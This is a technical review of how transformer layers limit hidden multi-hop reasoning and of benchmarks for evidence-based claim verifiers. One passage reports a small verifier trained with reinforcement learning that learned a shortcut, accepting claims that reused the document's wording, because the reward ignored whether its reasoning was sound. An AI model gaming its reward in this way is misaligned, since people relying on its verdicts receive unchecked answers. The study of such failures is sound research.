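A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. To update a token, a head compares it with every earlier token and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes the information from the earlier tokens in those proportions:

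new information for token *i* = sum over earlier tokens *j* of (weight of *j*) × (information from *j*)

The attention heads in a layer run at the same time, so none can use another's result. A lookup that depends on another lookup's result has to happen in a later layer.

Even simple copying takes two layers. Suppose a text contains "*Ulla* has" and later repeats "*Ulla*". An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "has". First, a head in an earlier layer records, for each word, the word before it, so "has" is marked as following "*Ulla*". The induction head, in a later layer, then searches for a word that followed "*Ulla*" and copies it.

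Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do this only if its size (the number of heads times the length of the lists times the number of bits per number) grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers are enough with one head in each and lists of a fixed length. A single layer has to be so large because each head passes on only a short summary of the text. Words in a single layer carry no record of their neighbours, so the heads can't identify which word followed the name, and their summaries would have to preserve every word that might matter.

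Practical language models have many layers, so this result doesn't limit them. But it shows that copying is already a chain of two steps.

### Heads that copy and heads that select

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do the copying in real language models. They hid one sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question about it. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. For each token of the answer, the researchers checked whether a head gave its highest weight to the same token in the needle. If it did, they counted the token as copied by that head. Each head then received a score:

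retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all tokens in the needle)

A head that copied 9 of 10 tokens would score 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and classified heads with averages above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

They then switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, and every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With some retrieval heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them off, the answer was made up, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

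This is good evidence that verbatim copying depends on a small group of heads. It is weaker evidence about checking paraphrases, because the score counts only exact copies. If a head attended to "room for 40 cars" while the model wrote "forty cars fit", the score would count only the word "cars".

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked instead for heads that select relevant text, whether or not the model copies it. They measured how much of a head's attention weight went from the words of a question to the passages needed to answer it. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 selecting heads were also among the top 32 copying heads. Switching off the 32 selecting heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while switching off the 32 copying heads did much less damage. Finding the right passage therefore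 seems to matter more than copying from it, even in a test of copying.

Selecting a passage and judging what it supports are different tasks. The researchers also used the selecting heads to pick five passages from a book, then asked the same model to use them to verify a claim about the book. Each claim required combining several pieces of evidence.

| Model | Relevant passages found | Score on the claims |
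|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.6% | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.2% | 74.1 |

All three models found nearly all the relevant passages, but the smallest model's score was only a third of the largest's. Most of that gap must come from how the models used the passages.

### A chain of lookups in twelve letters

To study chaining without the complications of language, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, defined the *k*-hop induction task. One hop takes a letter, finds its most recent earlier occurrence and moves to the letter that came next. Each further hop starts from the letter just reached. Their example is the string "baebcabebdea":

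| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

1. The string ends with an "a" at position 12. The most recent earlier "a" is at position 6, and the next letter is the "b" at position 7. One hop gives b.
2. Before the "b" at position 7, the most recent "b" is at position 4, and the next letter is the "c" at position 5. Two hops give c.
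3. There is no "c" before position 5, so three hops give no answer.

The third ferry claim has a similar structure, in which the Skarvik route leads to the *Ulla* and the *Ulla* leads to 40 cars.

A transformer can follow a long chain with fewer than one layer per hop because each layer updates all positions at the same time. Suppose every position already has a record of where two hops lead. In the next layer, each position can look up the record at the place two hops away and find where four hops lead. Another layer extends this to eight hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough for *k* hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Three layers are therefore enough for two hops, four layers for four hops, and six layers for sixteen hops.

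Small transformers can also learn the task from examples. When the researchers trained models with two to six layers, the four-layer model did well on up to 4 hops, the five-layer model on up to 8 and the six-layer model on up to 16.

The researchers also showed that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log *k*, but this proof assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is about many computers that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory to hold the whole problem. To determine whether *N* points form one ring or two rings of half the size, they would need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log *N*. Sanford and colleagues proved that such computers can simulate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds. A transformer that solved the *k*-hop task with far fewer layers would therefore contradict the conjecture.

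This lower bound also applies only to chains that get longer as the text does and to transformers whose heads and lists are small compared with the length of the chain. It therefore doesn't show that any particular model has too few layers for two or three hops.

### How much training a hidden chain needs

The proof that a few layers are enough shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples a small model needs to learn to complete chains without writing down the intermediate results.

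They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" None of the test questions appeared in training. The table shows how many training questions were enough for over 80% accuracy. In the last column, the model learned easier questions first, and the counts exclude those questions.

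| Hops | Possible combinations of relations | Training questions | Training questions, easier ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The number of questions needed depends mainly on the number of combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. When the researchers fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, only 400 combinations remained, and 20,000 questions were enough again.

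The trained four-hop model worked through the chain layer by layer. Changing its internal record of the first intermediate person had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the record of the next person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers *L*:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the length of the lists and *H* the number of heads in a layer. For a model of fixed size, this bound grows in proportion to *k*, much faster than log *k*. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the letter task, the prompt contains all the links, and each position can process its own part of the chain. In the task with invented people, the links are in the model's memory, and the proof assumes that the heads' weights don't depend on which person the question names.

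The bound is also very weak. The smallest GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and has 12 heads per layer. With 16-bit numbers, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer handling a million hops. The evidence that hidden chains are hard comes from the experiments rather than this formula.

### Two hops that fail in deep models

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which would be enough for over a billion hops by the logarithmic formula. A shortage of layers therefore can't explain failures on chains of two to four hops. Several experiments with two-hop questions suggest that what the model has learned matters more than how many layers it has.

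*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of general text. The prompt contained people's birth years, and each question required following a link from one person to another and then looking up a year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Without background text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy, and every other model stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the transformers' advantage. These models had only general training, so the result doesn't show what further training could achieve.

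Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on the facts themselves. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. They could combine an invented fact with a natural one, but not with another invented one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models fail when the second hop falls outside the patterns seen in training, even if they know both facts.

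In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of hops can't explain the gap.

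In these last three studies, the models took at least some of the facts from memory. This is a large difference from verification, where a model should take the facts from the evidence.

### Recent models without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to recall all the facts and answer immediately.

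| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's scores may be too high, because its reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt forced it to start with the answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

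The prompts for Gemini and Opus also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler gives a standard transformer more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so a lack of layers can't have caused the errors that the filler removed.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the facts for each hop as lookup tables in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of two-hop questions correctly. The tables were easier to use than ordinary text because the model could find each fact by exact matching.

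In September 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested two newer OpenAI models on 24 questions with reasoning turned off. One question requires identifying the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, counting the letters in the inventor's surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. Subramani made this chain of steps longer by describing the capital less directly.

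| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so the table describes one chain, not multi-hop questions in general. Subramani estimates from all his questions that Astra can handle about four or five hops and Sol two or three.

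Astra's design may offer only limited support for the depth explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends each token through some of the layers more than once. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of this method, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

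In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Baert (2026) quotes that statement and compares it with a test of long calculations. Each line of a calculation changes one of several variables, and the model must give a final value without writing anything else. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled calculations about seven times as long as GPT-4 did and four times as long as Sol did. Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, so Baert made two versions of the test that blocked the most obvious shortcuts. On these, Astra's lead over all the other models shrank to a factor of about three.

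If Pachocki's figure is right, the number of layers a token passes through is a poor predictor of a hidden chain's length. Subramani suggests that repeating layers gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early ones. Baert suggests that early layers might reuse results that deep layers computed for previous tokens, so the number of sequential steps would grow with the length of the text. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's design to settle this.

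### Claims and questions graded by hops

Hover, the multi-hop dataset in Seo and colleagues' tests, groups claims by whether checking them takes two, three or four Wikipedia articles. The number of articles is only a rough measure of chaining, because claims that need more articles also come with more text, and two articles can supply facts that don't form a chain.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, controlled the number of hops more closely. They tested 15 open models in October 2026 with reasoning turned off. In one task, they described a network of 50 to 60 points by listing the connected pairs, then asked the models to verify whether one point was exactly *k* steps from another. Accuracy was 93% to 100% at one step but only 49% to 56% at three, close to guessing.

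The other task used chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. In one condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar decoy chains. In another, the models had to recall the facts, and the researchers used only chains for which a model could recall every individual fact. The table shows the results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models.

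| Hops | Facts in the prompt | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | not given |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

At three hops, the same kind of model was near chance on the network and almost perfect on the facts. In a chain of facts, each item leads to exactly one other. In the network, each point has about three neighbours on average, and a three-step route counts only if there is no shorter one, so the model has to follow many routes and rule some out. A claim that no ship on a route can carry 50 cars would be similarly hard, because the verifier would have to check every ship.

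The models did best when the prompt gave the facts with their real names, which let them use both the prompt and their memory. They then answered 36% to 71% of the six-hop questions correctly. A good score on a multi-hop test based on Wikipedia, such as Hover, may therefore overstate how well a verifier can chain the evidence it is given.

### Questions that share no words with the passage

Induction heads work by finding a repeated word, and the letter task provides one at every hop. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark whose name stands for "no literal matching", removes this repetition. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the benchmark as 58 pairs, each made up of a question and a needle hidden in a long text, where the question and needle share as few words as possible. For example, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has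 been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

A model could fail on NoLiMa because it doesn't know where the opera house is, or because the question contains no word that helps it find the sentence. Low scores alone therefore don't show that chaining is the difficulty.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues adapted NoLiMa for newer models and required them to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one case, the models read that Stuart has been vegan for years and had to say who can't eat brandade, which contains fish. In some versions, a second sentence in the text supplied the connecting fact, and the models' citations were sometimes incomplete, as they were in the clinical study. Since the connecting fact was general knowledge, a model could have answered without using the second sentence.

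The researchers also tested questions that require combining two facts, both of which appear in the text. They wrote ten pairs of facts and scattered them among unrelated sentences. In texts of 10,000 characters (about 2,000 tokens), every frontier model gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials. The best models therefore no longer have serious trouble with two-hop chains in short texts. Some of the models, such as GPT-5, reason before answering, so the result doesn't measure how well models chain facts internally, without writing out the steps.

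### How errors add up

Longer chains would be harder even if a model had room for any number of steps, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, whatever happens in the others. The probability that two steps are both right is *p* × *p*, and every further step multiplies it by *p* again. For *k* steps, the result is:

probability that every step is right = *p*ᵏ

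With *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 4, the probability that all four steps are correct is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. A model that makes a mistake in one step out of twenty would therefore make an error in nearly one in five four-step chains.

The *k* in the formula is the total number of steps, while the number of layers a model needs depends only on the longest chain. The fourth ferry claim takes three lookups and a multiplication, so *k* is 4, but its longest chain is two hops.

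Some of these failures don't show up in a test with only two possible verdicts. If half the claims are supported and a verifier guesses whenever a step goes wrong, it still reaches the right verdict in half of those cases. A verifier that completes 81% of its chains without an error would have an accuracy of 0.81 + 0.19 / 2, or about 91%.

Long chains can succeed more often than the formula predicts because errors at different steps are not always independent. They often have a common cause, such as a badly formatted document. If 5% of documents caused errors at every step and the rest caused none, a model would complete 95% of its chains, however long they were. A model may also have memorized the final answer, or it may correct an earlier mistake.

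In other cases, the formula overestimates accuracy. Of the models Detkov and colleagues tested, Kimi did best on long chains of facts in the prompt. It completed 99% of the three-hop chains, which would mean *p* = 0.997 if the steps were independent. The table compares its scores on longer chains with *p*ᵏ for that value of *p*.

| Hops | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.7% | 81% |
| 5 | 98.3% | 58% |
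| 6 | 98.0% | 29% |

Kimi's success rate dropped faster with each added hop. Its four-hop score was 82% of its three-hop score, its five-hop score 72% of its four-hop score, and its six-hop score 50% of its five-hop score. A limit on how many steps the model can complete in one go would produce this pattern, but random slips at a constant rate wouldn't. The limit could come from the model's layers or its training. It seems to take effect after about three hops when the facts are in the prompt, so it can't explain errors on the simplest two-hop claims.

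Sánchez's financial questions show a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores correspond to a *p* of 1.00 for questions with two lookups and 0.92 for those with five. The questions with more lookups may also have been harder in other ways.

### What writing the steps down changes

A transformer produces its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out each intermediate answer can therefore handle a chain of *k* hops as *k* separate lookups. For example, once it has written that the ship on the Skarvik route is the *Ulla*, it can look up the ship's capacity as a one-hop question, starting again from the first layer.

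*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can complete without readable intermediate steps. An ordinary transformer's architecture puts an upper limit on this depth, so any longer computation has to pass through the written text. The researchers calculated such limits for Google's Gemma 3 models.

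Sanford and colleagues proved a related result for single-layer transformers. Such a model must write at least *k* tokens before answering the *k*-hop letter task unless its layer is very large, and a number of tokens proportional to *k* is enough. A written chain can therefore replace layers, but its length must grow with the number of hops, while the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

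Written reasoning also depends on copying. Wu and colleagues switched off retrieval heads in Mistral 7B while it answered mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and multi-hop questions from MuSiQue. Its scores hardly changed when it answered directly, but dropped sharply when it wrote out its reasoning, because it missed important information in the input. The researchers suggest that direct answers come mostly from memory. Alternatively, the scores for direct answers may already have been too low on some of these tests to fall much further.

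The limit on hidden chains therefore matters most for verifiers such as MiniCheck-7B, which give a verdict without writing anything first. A verifier that writes out its steps can avoid this limit, but its verdict won't necessarily be better. It still has to copy each fact correctly, and its chance of getting all *k* written steps right is still *p*ᵏ.

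## Reasoning before the verdict

A verifier that writes out its steps can get past the limit on hidden reasoning chains, so it should do better on claims that need inference. Rao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of one small model, one that writes a short rationale before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict.

### The same model with and without a rationale

Both versions started as Gemma 3 1B. The first, ThinknCheck, was trained on the 24,100 GPT-4o-mini traces described earlier and is apparently the same verifier as ClaimTrace. The second was trained on the same LLM-AggreFact examples without the reasoning.

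The table shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact, and plain accuracy on the claims made from school mathematics problems. Guessing would score 50 on all three.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | Arithmetic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, direct verdict | 55.7 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, prompted to reason first | 51.4 | not given | not given |
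| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck, trained on rationales and verdicts | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck-Science, with extra training | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Training on rationales added 20.6 points on LLM-AggreFact and brought the small model slightly above MiniCheck-7B, which has seven times as many parameters. On SciFact, the small model beat MiniCheck-7B by 14.7 points, although MiniCheck-7B performed only at chance there.

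Prompting the untrained model to reason lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4. A model this small may write wrong or irrelevant steps and then base its verdict on them. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right format and the right verdict. The untrained model reached only 52.6 this way. A model first trained on the rationales reached 74.2, still below ThinknCheck, and it drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's phrases. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so a shortcut that often gave the right verdict was also rewarded.

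At this size, then, writing out its reasoning helped the model only after it had learned from examples of good checking. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt and a short run of reinforcement learning, so a better prompt or better reinforcement learning might still work.

The 20.6-point gap probably overstates what writing the steps contributes. The best original MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 without written reasoning, so a small model can get far above 57.5 without it. The verdict-only version's 21.7 on SciFact is also strangely low, since a verifier that always gave the same answer would score 50. It may have scored so low because many of its outputs were unreadable and counted as wrong.

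The rationales also gave ThinknCheck much more to learn from than a yes or no. A third version, trained to give its verdict before its rationale, would separate the effect of learning from rationales from the effect of reasoning first. It would train on the same rationales but couldn't use the one it writes to reach its verdict.

ThinknCheck's lead over MiniCheck-7B may also come from its training data. ThinknCheck was trained on LLM-AggreFact's own development examples, while MiniCheck's training data is largely synthetic. Familiarity with the benchmark's labels could easily account for the 0.7-point difference.

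ThinknCheck was most accurate when its rationale was medium-length. With very short rationales it accepted too many claims, often because their words matched the evidence, and with very long ones it rejected too many. Harder claims tend to produce longer rationales, so this doesn't show that shortening the long ones would help.

### Arithmetic stays hard for the small model

ThinknCheck got 52.2% of the arithmetic claims right, barely better than guessing. Writing out the steps lets a model work through a calculation, but it still has to do the arithmetic correctly, and few of ThinknCheck's training examples required arithmetic.

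ThinknCheck-Science was trained on 614 extra examples from SciFact and 398 from the arithmetic claims, and its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 52.2% to 61.0%. Rao and colleagues don't say whether they removed those 398 from the 2,634 test claims. If they left them in and the model had memorised every one, memorisation alone would raise its score to about 59.4%. Scores on the other two benchmarks also rose slightly.

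### Ten attempts at a numerical claim

Larger models can calculate, but they may abandon a correct verdict as they reason. Chungkham and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning drift in *Think Right, Not More*. One claim they tested was that Kenyans abroad sent home a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One passage of evidence gives that figure, and another gives the total as 3,718 million US dollars, which was about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and answered "Conflicting" when the right label was "True".

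To estimate how common reasoning drift is, two people checked GPT-4o-mini's labels for the reasoning on 100 claims. Only 69% of the labels were right. After corrections, the reasoning had drifted on about 34% of the claims.

The definition requires a model to abandon accurate reasoning. The printed reasoning in the Kenyan example doesn't reach "True" and then abandon it, so the error could equally be a failure to convert currencies. The researchers also didn't compare these verdicts with the same model's verdicts without reasoning, and some might have been wrong either way. The 34% therefore measures only how often the reasoning went wrong in a certain way.

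To address this, they had the model reason about each claim ten times, with some randomness, and trained a second model to choose among the attempts. It takes the claim, the reasoning and the verdict, and scores how likely the verdict is to be right. They trained it on attempts at nearly 10,000 claims, with each attempt marked good if its verdict matched the fact-checkers' and bad if it didn't.

The table shows macro-F1 on QuanTemp, a set of real numerical claims labelled true, false or conflicting.

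| How the verdict is chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority of ten attempts | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Selector's choice from ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Selector used only on claims predicted to be complex | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice from ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Majority voting helped little because the attempts often contained the same mistake. On a claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of ten attempts answered "Conflicting" because one passage quoted the 1928 platform. The selector picked the tenth, which was right. Using the selector only on claims predicted to be complex gave the best results and was 1.8 times as fast as using it on every claim. The paper's headline gain of 18.8% is relative, and for Llama the gains over a single attempt were 8.4 and 9.1 points.

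Some of the improvement may come from learning which labels are common. The selector receives only the evidence that the reasoning repeats. With GPT-4o-mini, always using the selector raised F1 on false claims from 63.1 to 74.8 but lowered it on true claims from 40.7 to 26.3, as a bias towards "False" would. But Llama improved on all three labels and on 200 claims from another dataset, so bias can't be the whole explanation.

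A correct verdict somewhere among ten attempts, as in the last row of the table, is weak evidence that the model could work out the answer. With three possible labels, ten random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* turned this method into a competition task, in which systems rank ready-made reasoning traces and then give a verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, reached a macro-F1 of 59.0 in English. According to the paper, their ranking model received only the claim and each trace's verdict, so it could hardly have ranked the traces by the quality of their reasoning.

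Both teams' scores fell when they split claims into parts, from 53.2 to 51.8 for Chungkham and colleagues and from 59.0 to 55.8 for Sinha and Shrestha. The second drop may be partly due to the training labels, because each part received the whole claim's verdict. For example, "The *Ulla* has room for 40 cars and makes nine crossings a day" is false, so its first half would be labelled false even though it is true.

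### When more thinking can't help

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions, giving them progressively more room to reason but no documents or search. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

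Some models made more mistakes when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. With gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one trace, it began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure".

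Other studies are consistent with this. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on detected more false statements and said "uncertain" less often. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that 41.4% of reasoning traces without invented facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces that contained some. Harder questions may lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the paper also compares traces for the same question, and concludes that invented facts do make wrong answers more likely.

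The title of Zhao and colleagues' paper is broader than its results. A little reasoning was often much better than none, but the benefit then levelled off. A short amount of reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, whose questions need several steps. Part of the FRAMES gain came from declining fewer questions, since GPT-5 had declined 75% of them without reasoning.

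The researchers explain the levelling off with a result from information theory. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *A* is the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its response to a given question, then:

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

A response that depends only on the question and the model can't reveal more about the truth than the model already contains. For facts that can't be guessed from a pattern, this sets a minimum error rate. With *m* equally likely answers and logarithms to base 2, it is:

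probability of error ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

If a model has no information about which of 1,024 possible answers is correct, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%, however long its reasoning is.

A model that has never read about the Skarvik route can't work out which ship serves it, however long it reasons. Once the ferry text is in the prompt, the model has the information but still needs to connect it, and more reasoning can help with that.

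Zhao and colleagues saw the same contrast when they tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on questions about hard-to-find facts. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. This isn't a direct test of checking fixed evidence, because the extra reasoning with the tool may have gone into further searches as well as into reading the results.

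### Checking each step during the reasoning

The invented details in gpt-oss-20b's trace did damage because nothing checked them before the model built on them. *SAFE* adds such a check when a model answers multi-hop questions from ten supplied passages. The process has four stages:

1. The answering model writes one step, which links two things by one relation, such as "Skarvik route – served by – *Ulla*".
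2. A separate verifier compares the step with the passages and the earlier steps. It looks first for steps that loop or lead nowhere, then for facts missing from the passages, then for faulty logic.
3. If the step fails, the verifier names the fault and suggests a correction, and the model tries again, up to three times.
4. If the step passes, the model goes on to the next one, up to a limit of ten.

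One fault the verifier looks for is a skipped link in the reasoning. In one example, a model gave a director's date of death before establishing who had directed the film. In the ferry text, the same mistake would be stating the *Ulla*'s capacity before establishing that it serves the Skarvik route.

The verifier is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on 11,500 examples of sound and faulty steps. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

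| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no checking | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Model checks its own steps | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| Separate verifier | 90.8 | 90.3 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

The separate verifier raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average and by 11.7 on MuSiQue. Self-checking lowered average accuracy, although Llama 3.1 8B gained nearly eight points from it. A model that has misread a passage can easily misread it again when checking its own answer.

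Some of the gain may come from the verifier supplying the reasoning. All five models finished between 84.3% and 86.3%, after starting between 66.6% and 80.7%. Suggested corrections alone helped nearly as much as the full feedback, while diagnoses alone helped much less. The verifier had also trained on questions from the same three datasets, so a model that follows its suggestions benefits from that training as well as from the checks.

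Stronger models gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, on 300 questions each. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 mini fell by two points.

Before the tests, the researchers used a language model to remove questions whose passages didn't lead to the listed answer. It flagged 14.2% of MuSiQue's validation questions and 3.1% of HotpotQA's, though some of the flagged questions were sound. Such faulty questions may explain why verifiers in InteGround rejected some complete MuSiQue sets, but GPT-4o rejected more than half of the complete sets, far more than 14.2%.

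In a final experiment, the researchers removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to report the gap and write a search query. Average accuracy was 44.9% with the passage missing and 85.8% after the search. Every question in this test had a gap, so the test didn't measure how often the verifier reports a gap when nothing is missing.

### Scores with supplied evidence in late 2026

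The best LLM-AggreFact scores have hardly risen since MiniCheck-7B reached 77.4. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the highest published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.45, achieved by nimble-v4-max. The five highest-scoring systems are all decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A system therefore does not need to write out its reasoning to get a top score on this benchmark, as one would expect if most of the benchmark's claims only need to be matched against the evidence.

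Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, combined two decision models with an unnamed frontier model, and the combination scored 79.51. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.00 and the frontier model alone scored 79.63. None of these differences is statistically significant.

The combination's largest gain came on the long news summaries of AggreFact-CNN, partly because it also checked summaries one sentence at a time. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models alone caught 21. The same strictness made it reject more supported claims on WiCE, where it accepted 71% of them, compared with 88% for that decision model.

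*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims and found that more reasoning effort barely changed its score, from 73.8 at low effort to 74.1 at high effort. But the prompt included an instruction not to write out any reasoning, and Astra typically used only 21 hidden reasoning tokens at high effort, so the result is little evidence of how well it could do if it worked through each claim.

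Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells chatbots, also found that a decision model called Jev scored 73.3, nearly the same as Astra. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra.

OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A general inability to deduce therefore can't be what keeps verification scores near 80. Errors in the labels are probably part of the explanation. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, the six leading published systems all score between 59.0 and 60.6, and such different systems are unlikely to share one weakness so exactly. Cleaning the labels also raised o1's score considerably in Seo and colleagues' audit.

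A second difficulty is deciding how much support is enough. SciClaimEval, a 2026 competition on scientific claims, gives a model a claim and one table or figure from a paper. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with a slightly altered copy that should refute the claim. In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on both SciClaimEval tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on only the first.

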